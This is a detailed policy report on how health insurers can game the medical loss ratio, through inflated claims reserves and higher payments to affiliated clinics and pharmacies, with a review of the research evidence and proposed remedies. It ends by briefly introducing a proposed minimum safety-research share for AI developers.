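An insurer has to report what a year's care cost before it has seen all the bills, so it estimates the rest in its claims reserve. Suppose a patient has surgery in mid-December and the hospital's bill doesn't arrive until May, after the March 31 cutoff for counting payments. The insurer's first report can include the surgery only as part of the reserve. By the next year's filing, the insurer has paid most of these late bills and reports a revised figure for the earlier year, which it revises again in the filing after that.

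Plummer and Wempe (2021), in *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?*, give an example from Aetna's large-employer business in Ohio. Aetna first estimated its 2011 claims there at $86.8 million. Two years later, it put them at $88.3 million, so the first estimate was about $1.5 million too low.

Researchers can therefore check claims estimates after the fact, which they can't do for most kinds of spending. Insurers don't routinely revise their quality improvement figures, and no later bill would show whether a nurse's salary belonged in that category.

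Health insurers also have less room to misestimate claims than many other insurers, because most health claims settle within a year, while property and liability claims take at least five years on average. In Plummer and Wempe's data, insurers had already paid an average of 96.6 percent of a year's claims when they first reported them.

For the insurer in the worked example, that would leave about $12 million of its $365 million in claims unpaid. To add $14 million, it would have to more than double its reserve, which an auditor would probably notice. A smaller overstatement would be much harder to tell from ordinary caution.

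### What happens when the insurer corrects its estimate

If the ratio covered a single year, overstating claims by $14 million would eliminate the insurer's rebate. When the late bills totaled less than the estimate, the insurer could keep the difference as profit.

The insurer would have to report the lower figure in later filings, but Plummer and Wempe explain that it would not have to recalculate the original rebate. The rule also does not penalize an insurer just because an estimate turned out too high.

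The three-year average recovers some of the money, because the corrected figure counts toward the next two rebates. The table assumes that the insurer has adjusted premiums of $480 million a year and spends exactly 80 percent of them in every year except the weak one.

| Rebate paid for | Accurate estimates | Overstates the weak year by $14 million, then corrects it | Also overstates each of the next two years by $14 million |
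|---|---|---|---|
| Weak year | $4.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| Next year | $4.7 million | $4.7 million | $0 |
| Year after that | $4.7 million | $4.7 million | $0 |
| Total | $14 million | $9.3 million | $0 |

If the insurer overstates its claims once, customers still get two-thirds of the rebate money, but if it does so three years in a row, they get nothing. Each new overstatement offsets the correction of the last one. By the fourth year, the weak year has dropped out of the average, so the insurer can go back to accurate estimates.

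Customers can also lose rebates after a single overstatement. Suppose the insurer's counted spending rises to $398 million in the year after the weak one. With accurate estimates, it would pay $4.7 million in rebates for the weak year and none later. If it overstates its claims estimate for the weak year, it pays no rebates, because the next year's high claims offset the correction.

The averaging does make overstatement less attractive. The insurer has to add $14 million to its claims estimate to avoid a $4.7 million rebate, which lowers its reported profit for that year by a net $9.3 million. It gets the profit back when it corrects the estimate, but a manager whose bonus depends on that year's results might prefer to pay the rebate.

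### The first study: insurers with a rebate at stake

In *Accounting-Based Regulation*, Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018) studied how insurers revised their claims estimates. *The Accounting Review* published the study in 2021. The data covered several hundred insurers from 2003 to 2014, according to *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*, an article from Van Buskirk's business school, Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business.

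Honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low. The economists therefore checked whether insurers later lowered their claims estimates more often when accurate figures would have triggered a rebate.

Some insurers did overstate their claims estimates to avoid rebates. According to *Some Health Insurers Fudged Medical Spending Numbers* (2021), an account of the study in the trade publication ThinkAdvisor, 63 percent of firms with a stronger incentive to overestimate did so, compared with a baseline of 49 percent. The study's best-known result, that about 14 percent of the firms with an incentive manipulated their estimates, is inferred from this difference.

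The study's abstract shortens this to "approximately 14 percent of insurers", which makes the practice sound more common than the comparison implies, because most insurers meet the minimum and have no rebate to avoid.

The 14 percent figure may also be too low, because a simple count detects only the insurers whose inflated reserves turned an underestimate into an overestimate. About half of the insurers that inflated their reserves would probably have overestimated anyway. If the insurers that inflated were otherwise like the rest, about 27 percent of the firms with an incentive would have to inflate their estimates to raise the share that overestimated from 49 to 63 percent.

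Eastman and colleagues found the strongest evidence of overstated estimates at publicly traded insurers, especially those with poor financial reporting, which Fisher College of Business describes as companies that had to restate their accounts in the past. Careless bookkeeping alone should produce both overestimates and underestimates, so a tendency to overestimate is more suspicious.

The study estimated that insurers in its sample underpaid rebates by $219 million, or roughly 10 percent, over five years. Applying the same percentage to insurers outside the sample brings the total to about $400 million.

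### The second study: the ratio before management

Plummer and Wempe asked what each plan's ratio would have been if its first estimate had been right. (They call an insurer's business in one state and market a "plan".) They used the filings that insurers made to CMS for 2011 through 2015, which let them follow estimates for 2011, 2012 and 2013 for two years each. Their sample had 1,951 plans, and they measured the error in each estimate this way:

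> Claims error = (first estimate − estimate two years later) ÷ adjusted premiums

They then recalculated the ratio with the later estimate and called the result the "pre-managed" ratio. If the insurer in the worked example first reported $384 million in counted spending and later lowered it to $370 million, its claims error would be 2.9 percent of adjusted premiums. Its reported ratio would be 80 percent, and its pre-managed ratio would be 77.1 percent.

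Across all plans, the average claims error was only 0.05 percent of adjusted premiums, so insurers as a whole estimated their claims quite accurately. The errors differed between groups:

- **Below the minimum.** About 23 percent of plans had a pre-managed ratio below the minimum. Their claims errors were higher by 0.28 percent of adjusted premiums than those of plans that met the minimum by up to 10 percentage points.
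- **Far above the minimum.** Another 26 percent of plans exceeded the minimum by more than 10 points. Their claims errors were lower than the same comparison group's by 0.61 percent of adjusted premiums.

For the insurer in the worked example, 0.28 percent is about $1.3 million, a small part of a $14 million rebate. But this average includes plans that underestimated. Among plans below the minimum that overestimated, the average error was much larger, at 2.3 percent of claims, which would be about $8.4 million for the same insurer.

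A plan far above the minimum has no rebate to avoid, and it often has little or no profit because its claims are so high. By underestimating claims, it can report a higher profit and still comply. Among the plans in this group that underestimated claims and reported a profit, the underestimate averaged 34 percent of pre-tax profit. In 16 percent of these cases, it turned a loss into a profit. Callaghan and colleagues found that plans move toward the minimum from both sides, and adjusted estimates may therefore be part of the reason.

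Plummer and Wempe calculated the cost to customers in two ways. They first added up the actual errors at plans below the minimum, counting only as much of each overestimate as the plan needed to comply and subtracting the effect of underestimates. The total was $190 million over three years. They then applied the average effects at for-profit and nonprofit plans to the premiums of every plan below the minimum, which gave $325 million. Insurers paid $1.9 billion in rebates for those years, so customers would have received 10 to 17 percent more with accurate estimates.

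That is roughly $63 million to $108 million a year. HHS's estimates for overhead reported as quality improvement and for improper bonuses together came to about $62 million a year, so inflated reserves may have cost customers somewhat more than those two practices.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies give similar estimates of the total but differ on which insurers were responsible. Plummer and Wempe compare the other study's results by market with their own.

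| | Eastman and colleagues | Plummer and Wempe |
|---|---|---|
| Individual market | Overestimates | Not statistically significant (p = 0.11) |
| Small-group market | No evidence of overestimates | Overestimates |
| Large-group market | Overestimates | Overestimates |
| Publicly traded insurers | Stronger evidence than at other insurers | No significant difference in overestimates |

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. According to Plummer and Wempe, the other study measured errors after one year, while they measured them after two, when fewer bills were outstanding. They also controlled for whether a plan was profitable. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to say where regulators should look first.

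### Could the overestimates be innocent?

General caution can't explain these results. A cautious actuary might deliberately estimate high because an insurer that sets aside too little may be unable to pay its bills, but that caution would also affect insurers with no rebate at stake. The 49 percent baseline and the tiny average error suggest that most insurers were not especially cautious.

Plummer and Wempe tested whether insurers below the minimum had a legitimate reason for caution, such as claims that were harder to predict. They added several measures of how much a plan's claims and premiums varied, and the results hardly changed. The results also held when they compared each plan with itself over time, so they can't be explained by some plans always being more cautious than others.

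New markets, another possible reason for overestimates, can't explain Plummer and Wempe's findings, because they only tested estimates for 2011 through 2013. The ACA's exchanges opened in 2014, when insurers had little idea how sick their new customers would be. Most of the years in Eastman and colleagues' data also came before the exchanges.

Chance is harder to rule out, because both studies identify in hindsight which insurers had a rebate at stake. Suppose 100 insurers honestly expect to spend exactly 80 percent of premiums on care. About half will end up spending less, and those insurers will have both missed the minimum and overestimated their claims by chance. Real insurers' ratios are much more spread out, which weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The same effect would make plans with unexpectedly high claims look as if they had underestimated on purpose.

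It is hard to separate bad luck from manipulation in claims estimates, and Plummer and Wempe discuss a version of this problem. They argue that revised claims are a fairly precise measure and that sorting plans into broad groups limits the distortion. They also got the same results when they replaced the exact estimation errors with rough rankings. These steps help but don't fully solve the problem.

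Plans that would otherwise have reported a small loss underestimated claims the most, as they would if managers were trying to show a profit. This is the study's best evidence against chance, because if the underestimates were only bad luck, the plans with the largest losses should have underestimated the most. The finding concerns profits rather than rebates, but it makes it more plausible that managers adjust their estimates when they have a reason to.

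Eastman and colleagues had the advantage of data from before 2011, when insurers had no federal rebate to avoid. Together, the studies are good evidence that some insurers inflated their reserves because of the rule. The dollar estimates are less certain because they include some of the insurers' honest mistakes.

Nobody can use these methods to prove that a particular insurer cheated. Van Buskirk told Fisher College of Business that when an insurer's estimate turns out too high, the data can't show whether it was biased or made in good faith. An examiner might learn more from the insurer's records, but Plummer and Wempe counted only 24 federal examinations by December 2020.

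### Two ways to remove the incentive

In the American Accounting Association's *Study* (2021), a press release about the first study, Eckles suggested that regulators could either count only the claims that insurers have paid or claw back rebates that insurers avoided by overestimating claims.

Counting only paid claims would remove the need for estimates, but it would also exclude real bills that arrive late. If the insurer in the worked example had $12 million in unpaid claims, excluding them would lower its ratio by 2.5 percentage points. It would then owe another $12 million in rebates, even though it still had to pay those claims.

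Regulators could avoid this by counting each payment in the year the insurer makes it, regardless of when the patient received care. Late bills from the previous year would roughly replace the ones still to come. This would work well for an insurer of steady size, but a fast-growing one would appear to spend too little on care because its premiums would rise before its payments did. An insurer could also change its ratio by paying bills a few weeks earlier or later. Waiting until nearly all the bills arrived would solve both problems, but customers would get their rebates much later.

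With a clawback, regulators would recalculate the original rebate once they had the revised claims, and the insurer would pay the difference. Fisher College of Business notes that regulators already collect the necessary data. Regulators wouldn't have to prove intent, because an insurer would repay the money whether it had overstated its claims deliberately or by mistake.

A clawback would have its own complications:

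- The insurer would have the use of the money for up to two years, so regulators would need to charge interest to remove the incentive completely.
- Some customers would have moved or changed insurers by then, and many of the extra payments would be small.
- An insurer that had underestimated its claims would have paid too much in rebates, and could reasonably ask for credit.
- The three-year average already recovers part of the money, so regulators would have to avoid charging for the same shortfall twice.

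A clawback still seems better than counting only paid claims. Its problems are mostly administrative, and insurers have mailed corrected rebates years late before, as Anthem did in 2026. Counting only paid claims would make the ratio less accurate, even for insurers that estimate honestly.

The federal regulation still counts claims reserves as well as paid claims. It had no automatic clawback when Plummer and Wempe published their study in 2021, and they urged policymakers to consider limiting insurers' ability to raise their ratios through estimates.

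## Can an insurer meet the ratio by paying companies it owns?

An insurer whose parent company also owns clinics or pharmacies can meet the ratio by paying them more for the same care. The payments count as claims and raise the ratio, but the money stays in the group. Economists call this tunneling. The group moves profit from a regulated company to an unregulated one through transfer prices, which are the prices that companies under one owner charge each other.

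The best evidence that insurers have done it comes from Medicare's drug plans. The evidence on doctors, surgery centers and hospitals is mixed.

### How the money moves

Suppose the insurer in the worked example buys $100 million of its $365 million in care from clinics its parent owns, at the prices an unrelated clinic would charge. It owes a $14 million rebate, but would owe nothing if the clinics raised their prices by 14 percent.

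| | No minimum ratio | Pays the rebate | Pays its own clinics $14 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted spending | $370 million | $370 million | $384 million |
| Ratio | 77.1 percent | 77.1 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Rebate | $0 | $14 million | $0 |
| Left in the insurer for overhead and profit | $110 million | $96 million | $96 million |
| Extra profit at the clinics | $0 | $0 | $14 million |
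| Total for the parent | $110 million | $96 million | $110 million |

The parent ends up with as much as it would have had without the rule. An insurer that lets claims rise at unrelated hospitals also avoids the rebate, but the hospitals get the money. Customers lose their $14 million rebate either way, and patients who owe a percentage of each bill also pay more.

Tunneling is also harder to detect than the other ways of inflating the ratio. An insurer that overestimates its unpaid claims must report a lower figure later, and an examiner can check whether office rent belongs under quality improvement. But when an insurer pays a higher price to a clinic it owns, the bill and the payment are real, so every entry in the filing can be accurate.

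The insurer could also keep raising its payments to companies its parent owns after it reaches 80 percent. Each extra dollar of claims would still allow up to $1.25 in premiums, and the parent would keep all of it. Only competition or a regulator who reviews premiums would limit this.

### Where the gap in the rule lies

An insurer can't count an outside vendor's margin as a claim. But the profit of a clinic or doctor's practice is part of the price of care, so it counts in full. A parent company that owns both a vendor and a clinic could therefore have the vendor pay the clinic more, which would turn the vendor's margin into a claim.

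Fixed payments to groups of doctors also count toward the ratio. According to the think tank FREOPP, the rules accept payments to providers without an arm's-length test of whether an unrelated buyer would have paid the same price. CMS's 2022 limits on provider bonuses did not address the ordinary price of a visit or a prescription.

Medicare has the same gap. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules*, a 2023 policy paper, explains that a parent company can raise a Medicare Advantage plan's ratio through transfer prices without giving up any profit.

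### How much money passes between related companies

The sums are very large. Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance* collects them from the companies' financial reports for 2025.

| Business | Revenue | From related companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth's Optum Health (doctors and clinics) | $100.5 billion | $63.6 billion | 63 percent |
| UnitedHealth's Optum Rx (drug benefits) | $154.6 billion | $96.9 billion | 63 percent |
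| CVS's pharmacies and stores | $139.4 billion | $45.6 billion | 33 percent |
| Elevance's health services | $28.3 billion | $21.2 billion | 75 percent |
| Humana's pharmacies | $13.0 billion | $11.7 billion | 90 percent |
| Humana's primary care clinics | $6.0 billion | $3.8 billion | 63 percent |

Kaiser Permanente, which has long combined insurance, hospitals and doctors, is harder to compare because it doesn't publish the same reports. Its health plans paid at least $67.5 billion to its hospitals and medical groups in 2024.

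If Optum Health raised the prices it charges its affiliates by 1 percent, $636 million would move, not far below the $759 million in commercial rebates expected for 2026. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because much of Optum Health's revenue may come from Medicare and Medicaid plans, which don't pay those rebates.

These figures are evidence of opportunity. A company that paid its own clinics exactly the market price would report similar totals.

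Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* (2023) looked for signs that insurers were raising their ratios by paying companies they own. Across Medicare Advantage plans from 2016 to 2019, a 10-percentage-point higher share of spending on related businesses was associated with about $140, or 1.4 percent, more spending per member. If premiums stayed the same, that extra spending would add 1.3 points to a plan's ratio.

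That association is weak evidence of tunneling. The researchers couldn't see transfer prices, and plans that buy from related businesses may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with the rule. After the researchers adjusted for how sick members were, the estimate for same-year spending was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Plans with a high related share also generally had lower ratios than other plans, whereas successful tunneling on its own would raise the ratio. However, plans with low ratios have the most reason to try tunneling.

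### Drug prices before and after Medicare's minimum

Medicare's drug benefit, Part D, allows a better test because private insurers run the plans, several of those insurers own pharmacies, and the 85 percent minimum took effect on January 1, 2014.

*Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) uses drug claims from 2010 through 2016 for a random 20 percent of Part D members. It is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and has not been peer reviewed. It follows seven companies that owned both plans and pharmacies: UnitedHealthcare, Humana, CVS, Express Scripts, Aetna, Cigna and Kaiser. Together they covered more than 70 percent of Part D members in 2014.

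The economists compared what a plan paid its own pharmacies for a day's supply of a drug with what it paid unrelated pharmacies for the same drug in the same year, and measured how the difference changed after the minimum took effect. Neither a general rise in drug prices nor a switch to costlier drugs can explain a change in that difference. But the measure is relative, so if unrelated pharmacies cut a price by 10 percent and the insurer's own pharmacies didn't, the study would record an increase of about 11 percent.

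Prices at insurers' own pharmacies rose by 9.5 percent relative to prices at other pharmacies (95 percent confidence interval, 8.6 to 10.4 percent). The study also split the plans by their 2014 ratios, on the assumption that those below 90 percent had the most reason to be concerned about meeting the minimum.

| Type of drug | Average price per day at unrelated pharmacies, 2012 | Relative increase, all plans | Plans below 90 percent | Plans above 90 percent |
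|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $2.59 | 9.5% | 17.8% | 2.9% |
| Generic | $0.82 | 11.2% | 20.5% | 3.7% |
| Brand-name | $7.09 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Specialty | $47.35 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The increase at plans below 90 percent was about six times the increase at plans above it.

Before the rule, insurers paid their own pharmacies about 6 percent less than they paid other pharmacies for the same drug. A relative increase of 9.5 percent would turn that discount into a markup of about 3 percent. An examiner who saw only the later prices might have found nothing unusual.

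Most prescriptions are for cheap generics, so the 9.5 percent figure overstates the effect on spending. Kakani and colleagues estimate that tunneling added $1.2 billion to drug spending from 2014 through 2016. That was about 2 percent of what the insurers spent at their own pharmacies and 5 percent of their profits. The added spending was still large for the pharmacies, whose net margins average about 4 percent.

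If a plan buys a fifth of its drugs from its own pharmacies, spending 2 percent more there would raise its ratio by less than half a percentage point. That alone could have moved few plans from below the minimum to meeting it. The study measures the change in prices, not how many plans avoided a repayment because of it.

### Who paid for the increase

About three-quarters of the $1.2 billion went from one part of a company to another. Outsiders paid the other $302 million, or 25 percent:

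- Medicare paid $259 million, which was 21 percent of the total increase.
- Patients paid $22 million.
- Drug manufacturers paid $21 million.

Medicare paid the most because it covered 80 percent of drug costs for patients whose annual spending had passed a high threshold. When a plan paid its own pharmacy more for those patients' drugs, Medicare's bill rose automatically. Medicare also covered the deductibles of many low-income members.

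Other patients paid through their deductibles, because they owe the full price of a drug until they meet the deductible. Once patients had met it, Kakani and colleagues found no convincing sign that tunneling raised what they paid. Insurers can set separate copayments for mail-order prescriptions, and these companies usually kept unrelated pharmacies out of their mail-order networks, so they could raise what the plan paid without raising what the patient paid.

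The estimate leaves out any effect on premiums. Medicare subsidizes about three-quarters of the expected cost of basic drug coverage, which is based on the plans' bids. If higher pharmacy prices led plans to bid more, taxpayers and members paid more than estimated.

### How far the drug study can be trusted

Prices at related and unrelated pharmacies moved together before 2013, which supports the comparison. The result also held under many changes of method. Estimates ranged from 6.0 percent, when the economists kept extreme prices in the data, to 12.2 percent, when they gave more weight to longer prescriptions. Leaving out Kaiser, whose members use Kaiser pharmacies almost exclusively, made little difference.

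The study may understate tunneling. If the minimum also made insurers less careful about prices at unrelated pharmacies, comparing those pharmacies with the insurers' own would hide part of the increase. The study also covers only pharmacies, although the same companies own clinics and home health agencies. It leaves out adjustments that plans and pharmacies made after a sale, but these were only 1.3 percent of Part D sales in 2015.

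The timing is harder to explain, because prices at the insurers' own pharmacies began to rise in 2013, a year before the minimum applied. Kakani and colleagues interpret this as preparation, since CMS proposed the detailed rules that February and completed them in May. But spending in 2013 didn't count toward the 2014 ratio, so paying more that early didn't help a plan meet the minimum. Preparation would make sense if pharmacy contracts take time to change, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

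The sixfold difference comes mainly from stand-alone drug plans, where the increase was 22.7 percent at plans with low ratios and 1.7 percent at the rest. Among Medicare Advantage plans that include drug coverage, the increases were 11.0 and 8.1 percent. Tunneling would produce roughly this pattern, because almost all of a stand-alone plan's claims are for drugs, so raising pharmacy prices increases its ratio more.

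But low-ratio and high-ratio plans tended to belong to different companies. Half of CVS's plans had ratios below about 87 percent in 2014, while three-quarters of Express Scripts's were above 95. If CVS changed its pharmacy pricing in 2013 for some other reason, that could explain part of the difference. The economists repeated their analysis without Kaiser but not without CVS. They also had to sort plans by ratios from after the rule began, because no earlier ones existed. Tunneling could have moved some plans into the high-ratio group.

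Even so, this is good evidence of tunneling. Another explanation would have to account for why prices rose around 2013 specifically where the plan and the pharmacy had the same owner, and why they rose more at plans with low ratios. Medicare's payments for high-cost patients gave companies a separate reason to charge more at their own pharmacies, but those payments existed before 2013, so they can't easily explain the change.

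### What UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's doctors

Most insurers spend more on doctors and clinics than on pharmacies. UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, and Optum, which counts more than 90,000 doctors in its network. Optum employs only about 10,000 of them, according to Daniel Arnold of Brown University, who discussed his research on the company on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*. The rest have looser financial ties to Optum.

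*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) uses prices that insurers must now publish under federal transparency rules. According to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* (Becker's ASC), the study covered 385,434 prices for 14 procedure codes at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas. It compared UnitedHealthcare with Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield plans.

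The 17 percent in the headlines comes from comparing UnitedHealthcare's payments with its rivals'. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62 percent more than its rivals did and paid other practices 38 percent more, and 1.62 divided by 1.38 is 1.17. Several accounts, including one from Brown University School of Public Health, misread the figure as the difference between what UnitedHealthcare pays Optum practices and what it pays other practices.

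Unlike a direct comparison, this measure accounts for two other possible reasons for higher payments to Optum. If Optum's doctors were more expensive in general, rival insurers would pay them more too. If UnitedHealthcare paid everyone more, it would outpay rivals by just as much at other practices.

Where UnitedHealthcare had at least 25 percent of the market, the figure was 61 percent. Arnold and Fulton had expected a higher figure there, because the minimum ratio is more likely to limit an insurer's profit where it faces little competition.

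The study covers only 2024 prices, so it can't show whether UnitedHealthcare raised a practice's fees after Optum bought it, or whether the ratio was the reason. UnitedHealthcare might also pay Optum's doctors more to help Optum crowd out independent practices. Arnold thinks this motive matters less for now, because Optum dominates few local markets. He told Health Affairs that his "feeling" was that the ratio explained the results.

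A bigger problem is that payments from UnitedHealthcare to Optum made up less than 0.2 percent of the sample, or fewer than 800 prices. The 61 percent figure is based on even fewer, and Arnold and Fulton acknowledged that the results might not apply to other services.

UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it pays Optum in line with other providers. It argued it couldn't offer competitive plans if it paid its own doctors 17 percent more. That argument is weakest in markets with little competition, where the reported difference was largest. The company also criticized the small sample, with good reason, and said the study's funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, had known biases. Both also helped pay for Kakani and colleagues' research. The funding is relevant, but it doesn't change the prices the insurers themselves published.

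Other research is consistent with Arnold and Fulton's results. The news site STAT found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare paid 13 of 16 Optum practices more than other practices in the same area for common services, according to Healthcare Dive. Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) describes a working paper from the same year, which found that spending increased after the purchases while care stayed the same. Tunneling would have that effect, but so would a larger group of doctors using its bargaining power to charge more.

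### Surgery centers and hospitals

UnitedHealth also owns about 300 surgery centers, where the pattern is reversed. The Becker's ASC article *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* reports on a study in the September 2026 issue of *Health Affairs* that compared average facility fees in 2023.

| Procedure and owner of the center | UnitedHealthcare paid | Rival insurers paid | Difference |
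|---|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy (joint surgery), UnitedHealth | $4,401 | $5,840 | −25 percent |
| Arthroscopy, other owners | $5,463 | $7,149 | −24 percent |
| Colonoscopy, UnitedHealth | $1,690 | $3,315 | −49 percent |
| Colonoscopy, other owners | $2,618 | $3,502 | −25 percent |

By Arnold and Fulton's measure, applied to these averages, UnitedHealthcare paid its own centers about 1 percent less for arthroscopy and 32 percent less for colonoscopy. An insurer trying to inflate its claims would pay its own centers more.

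The two studies don't contradict each other, since a company can set high prices in one business and low prices in another. Low fees at surgery centers may help UnitedHealthcare sell coverage, especially to self-funded employers, to which the ratio doesn't apply. Common ownership doesn't always inflate prices, as the colonoscopy findings show.

Hospital systems linked to Medicare Advantage plans also vary in whether they charge related and unrelated plans different prices. *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices* (Mackleby et al., 2026) found that 66 to 73 percent of these hospitals charged both kinds of plan similar prices in 2024. On average, related plans paid 5.3 percent more than unrelated plans for the same procedure at the same hospital. The gap was wider where a few insurers dominated the Medicare Advantage market, much as it was for Optum's doctors.

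A plan's ratio alone is weak evidence of whether it is overpaying. *Hospital–Medicare Advantage vertical integration and medical loss ratios* (Bejarano, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) compared 173 organizations that run Medicare Advantage plans. Those owned by a hospital had an average ratio of 94.3 percent, against 89.7 percent for those with no hospital ties. Tunneling would tend to raise claims, but the hospital-owned group's claims were lower, at about $12,230 per member compared with $12,537. Their ratios were higher because their premiums were lower by a larger amount, at about $12,957 per member compared with $14,067.

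Healthier members or cheaper locations could explain those differences, and the study couldn't adjust for either. But the average plan in this group had a ratio of 94 percent, so it didn't need to inflate its claims to meet an 85 percent minimum.

### Payments without a price

Researchers can test the price of a colonoscopy or a prescription, but many payments to doctors have no such price because the insurer pays a fixed monthly amount for each patient or a fee for coordinating care.

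In 2023, these payments rose by an average of 40.4 percent in Connecticut, Delaware, Massachusetts, Oregon and Rhode Island, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025). Medicare Advantage insurers accounted for most of the increase. January Angeles and Michael Bailit, of the consulting firm Bailit Health, argued that insurers that own doctors' practices could use the payments to inflate their reported medical spending.

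The state data don't show that this happened, because the 40.4 percent covers all providers, including many with no ties to an insurer. Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical loss ratio rules* reports that health policy experts usually welcome this kind of growth, because fixed payments give doctors a reason to keep patients well instead of billing for more visits.

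The figure does show where tunneling would be hardest to find. If an insurer raises its monthly payment to its own clinics from $300 to $340 per patient, the extra $40 might cover the cost of treating sicker patients, improve care or increase profits. An examiner would need the clinics' accounts to tell which.

Louisiana made a more direct accusation in a 2022 lawsuit over its Medicaid program, alleging that UnitedHealthcare's Louisiana plan counted overpayments to its sister company, Optum Rx, as expenses that helped it meet the state's required ratio. The case was still unresolved in November 2025, when it was back before a state appeals court, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

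### Did the rule cause insurers to buy clinics?

Nobody has shown that the medical loss ratio led insurers to buy more medical practices or pharmacies. Kakani and colleagues suggest that the ACA may have strengthened the incentive to own pharmacies by making pharmacy profit safer than insurance profit. The timing fits, since insurers bought many more practices after 2010 than before. In *Insurance Regulations and Vertical Integration*, Cappello and Abraham set out to test whether Medicare's minimum ratio led to more mergers, but their summary of the project gives no results.

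Companies had other reasons to merge. Hospitals were the main buyers of doctors' practices for much of the past decade, and private equity firms have joined them more recently. No minimum ratio applies to either. Arnold says hospitals buy practices because doctors who work for a hospital send it their patients.

Owning surgery centers can also be profitable because of what other insurers pay. Healthcare Dive reported on a study that found prices rose 11 percent at surgery centers after Optum bought them. UnitedHealthcare's rivals paid those higher prices, so the increase did not help UnitedHealthcare meet its own ratio.

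Common ownership can save money, too. Insurers and clinics under one owner can share records and coordinate a patient's care. They can also avoid a double markup. Suppose a visit costs a clinic $80, the clinic charges the insurer $100, and the insurer adds its own margin. A single owner could price the visit internally at $80, add one margin and sell cheaper insurance. The 6 percent discount that insurers got at their own pharmacies before 2013 may have come partly from avoiding the double markup.

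The minimum ratio discourages such savings. If the clinics in the worked example cut their prices to the insurer by $5 million, the rebate the insurer owes would rise from $14 million to $19 million. The price cut would leave the parent worse off unless the insurer also lowered its premiums enough to win new customers.

### Possible remedies

Regulators could change what an insurer may count when it pays a related company. Suppose the clinics in the worked example raise their charges from $100 million to $114 million for care that costs them $95 million to provide.

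| What counts toward the ratio | Clinic spending counted | Total counted spending | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price the insurer paid (current rule) | $114 million | $384 million | $0 |
| The price an unrelated clinic would charge | $100 million | $370 million | $14 million |
| The clinics' own costs | $95 million | $365 million | $19 million |

Counting only an arm's-length price, meaning what an unrelated clinic would charge, would exactly undo the tunneling. Tax authorities already use this standard to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. In its 2023 policy paper, Brookings proposed using Medicare's fee schedules as the benchmark for Medicare Advantage, because those plans usually pay doctors and hospitals close to Medicare's prices.

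Commercial insurance has no such schedule, and the choice of benchmark could considerably change how much of a payment counts toward the ratio. Suppose rival insurers pay $100 for a visit at any practice. Based on Arnold and Fulton's averages, UnitedHealthcare would pay about $162 at an Optum practice and $138 elsewhere. It would lose credit for $24 of the Optum payment if the benchmark were what it pays other doctors, or $62 if the benchmark were what rivals pay Optum.

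Drug prices are even harder to check, because they depend on rebates and fees that only the companies can see. For pharmacy benefit managers, Brookings suggested that CMS and each company agree on a pricing method in advance, as tax authorities sometimes do. A price test would also do little about fixed monthly payments for patients' care unless regulators could estimate what that care should cost.

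Milliman's *Medical loss ratio requirements* (2026) also discusses a benchmark based on usual and customary prices. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug makers' trade group, commissioned the paper. PhRMA's members have long blamed insurers and their pharmacy benefit managers for high drug costs, so the group has an interest in drawing attention to those companies' profits. Milliman's theoretical example shows how a company could exceed the intended limit on profit, but it isn't evidence that any company has.

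Kakani and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting the whole company's health care profits. Such a limit would correspond to the last row of the table if the ratio counted the clinics' costs instead of their prices. Regulators wouldn't need a market price, so the approach could also cover fixed payments and drugs.

A ratio for the whole company would, however, treat clinics differently depending on who owned them. In the example, an independent clinic's normal $5 million profit counts as a claim, but the same profit at a related clinic would not. The rule would therefore discourage even mergers that save money. It would also move the classification problem into the clinics, where someone would have to decide how much of the rent, billing staff and executive pay was medical care.

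Disclosure would be the simplest change, and the others would depend on it. Brookings proposed in 2023 that Medicare Advantage companies report which related businesses serve their plans and what those businesses charge. Identifying the businesses takes work. UnitedHealth has more than 2,600 subsidiaries, and Brookings researchers could find only about 2,500 of them in the company's latest filings. A definition based on ownership would also miss most of the 90,000 doctors in Optum's network, because they have financial arrangements with the company but aren't its employees.

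The most practical course is probably to require disclosure first, then apply an arm's-length test to services with a good benchmark, such as office visits in Medicare Advantage. Kakani and colleagues recommend that federal audits examine payments between related companies more regularly, and CMS announced in 2025 that it would audit more Medicare Advantage plans. Auditors would need to see the books of the clinics and pharmacies as well as the insurer's. Anthem's Colorado company, for example, could give CMS only an estimate of its pharmacy benefit manager's margin.

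## What safety share has been proposed for AI developers, and how far does the comparison hold?

California state senator Josh Becker wants major AI developers to devote a minimum percentage of their research to safety. Prominent AI researchers have asked companies to devote one-third, and OpenAI once promised 20 percent of its computing power.

A safety share has the same basic form as the medical loss ratio, but it would be much harder to verify. Insurers mostly count payments for treating particular patients, and doctors and hospitals keep their own records of that treatment. For a safety share, regulators would depend mainly on the developer's own account of what its research was for.

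### Becker's bill

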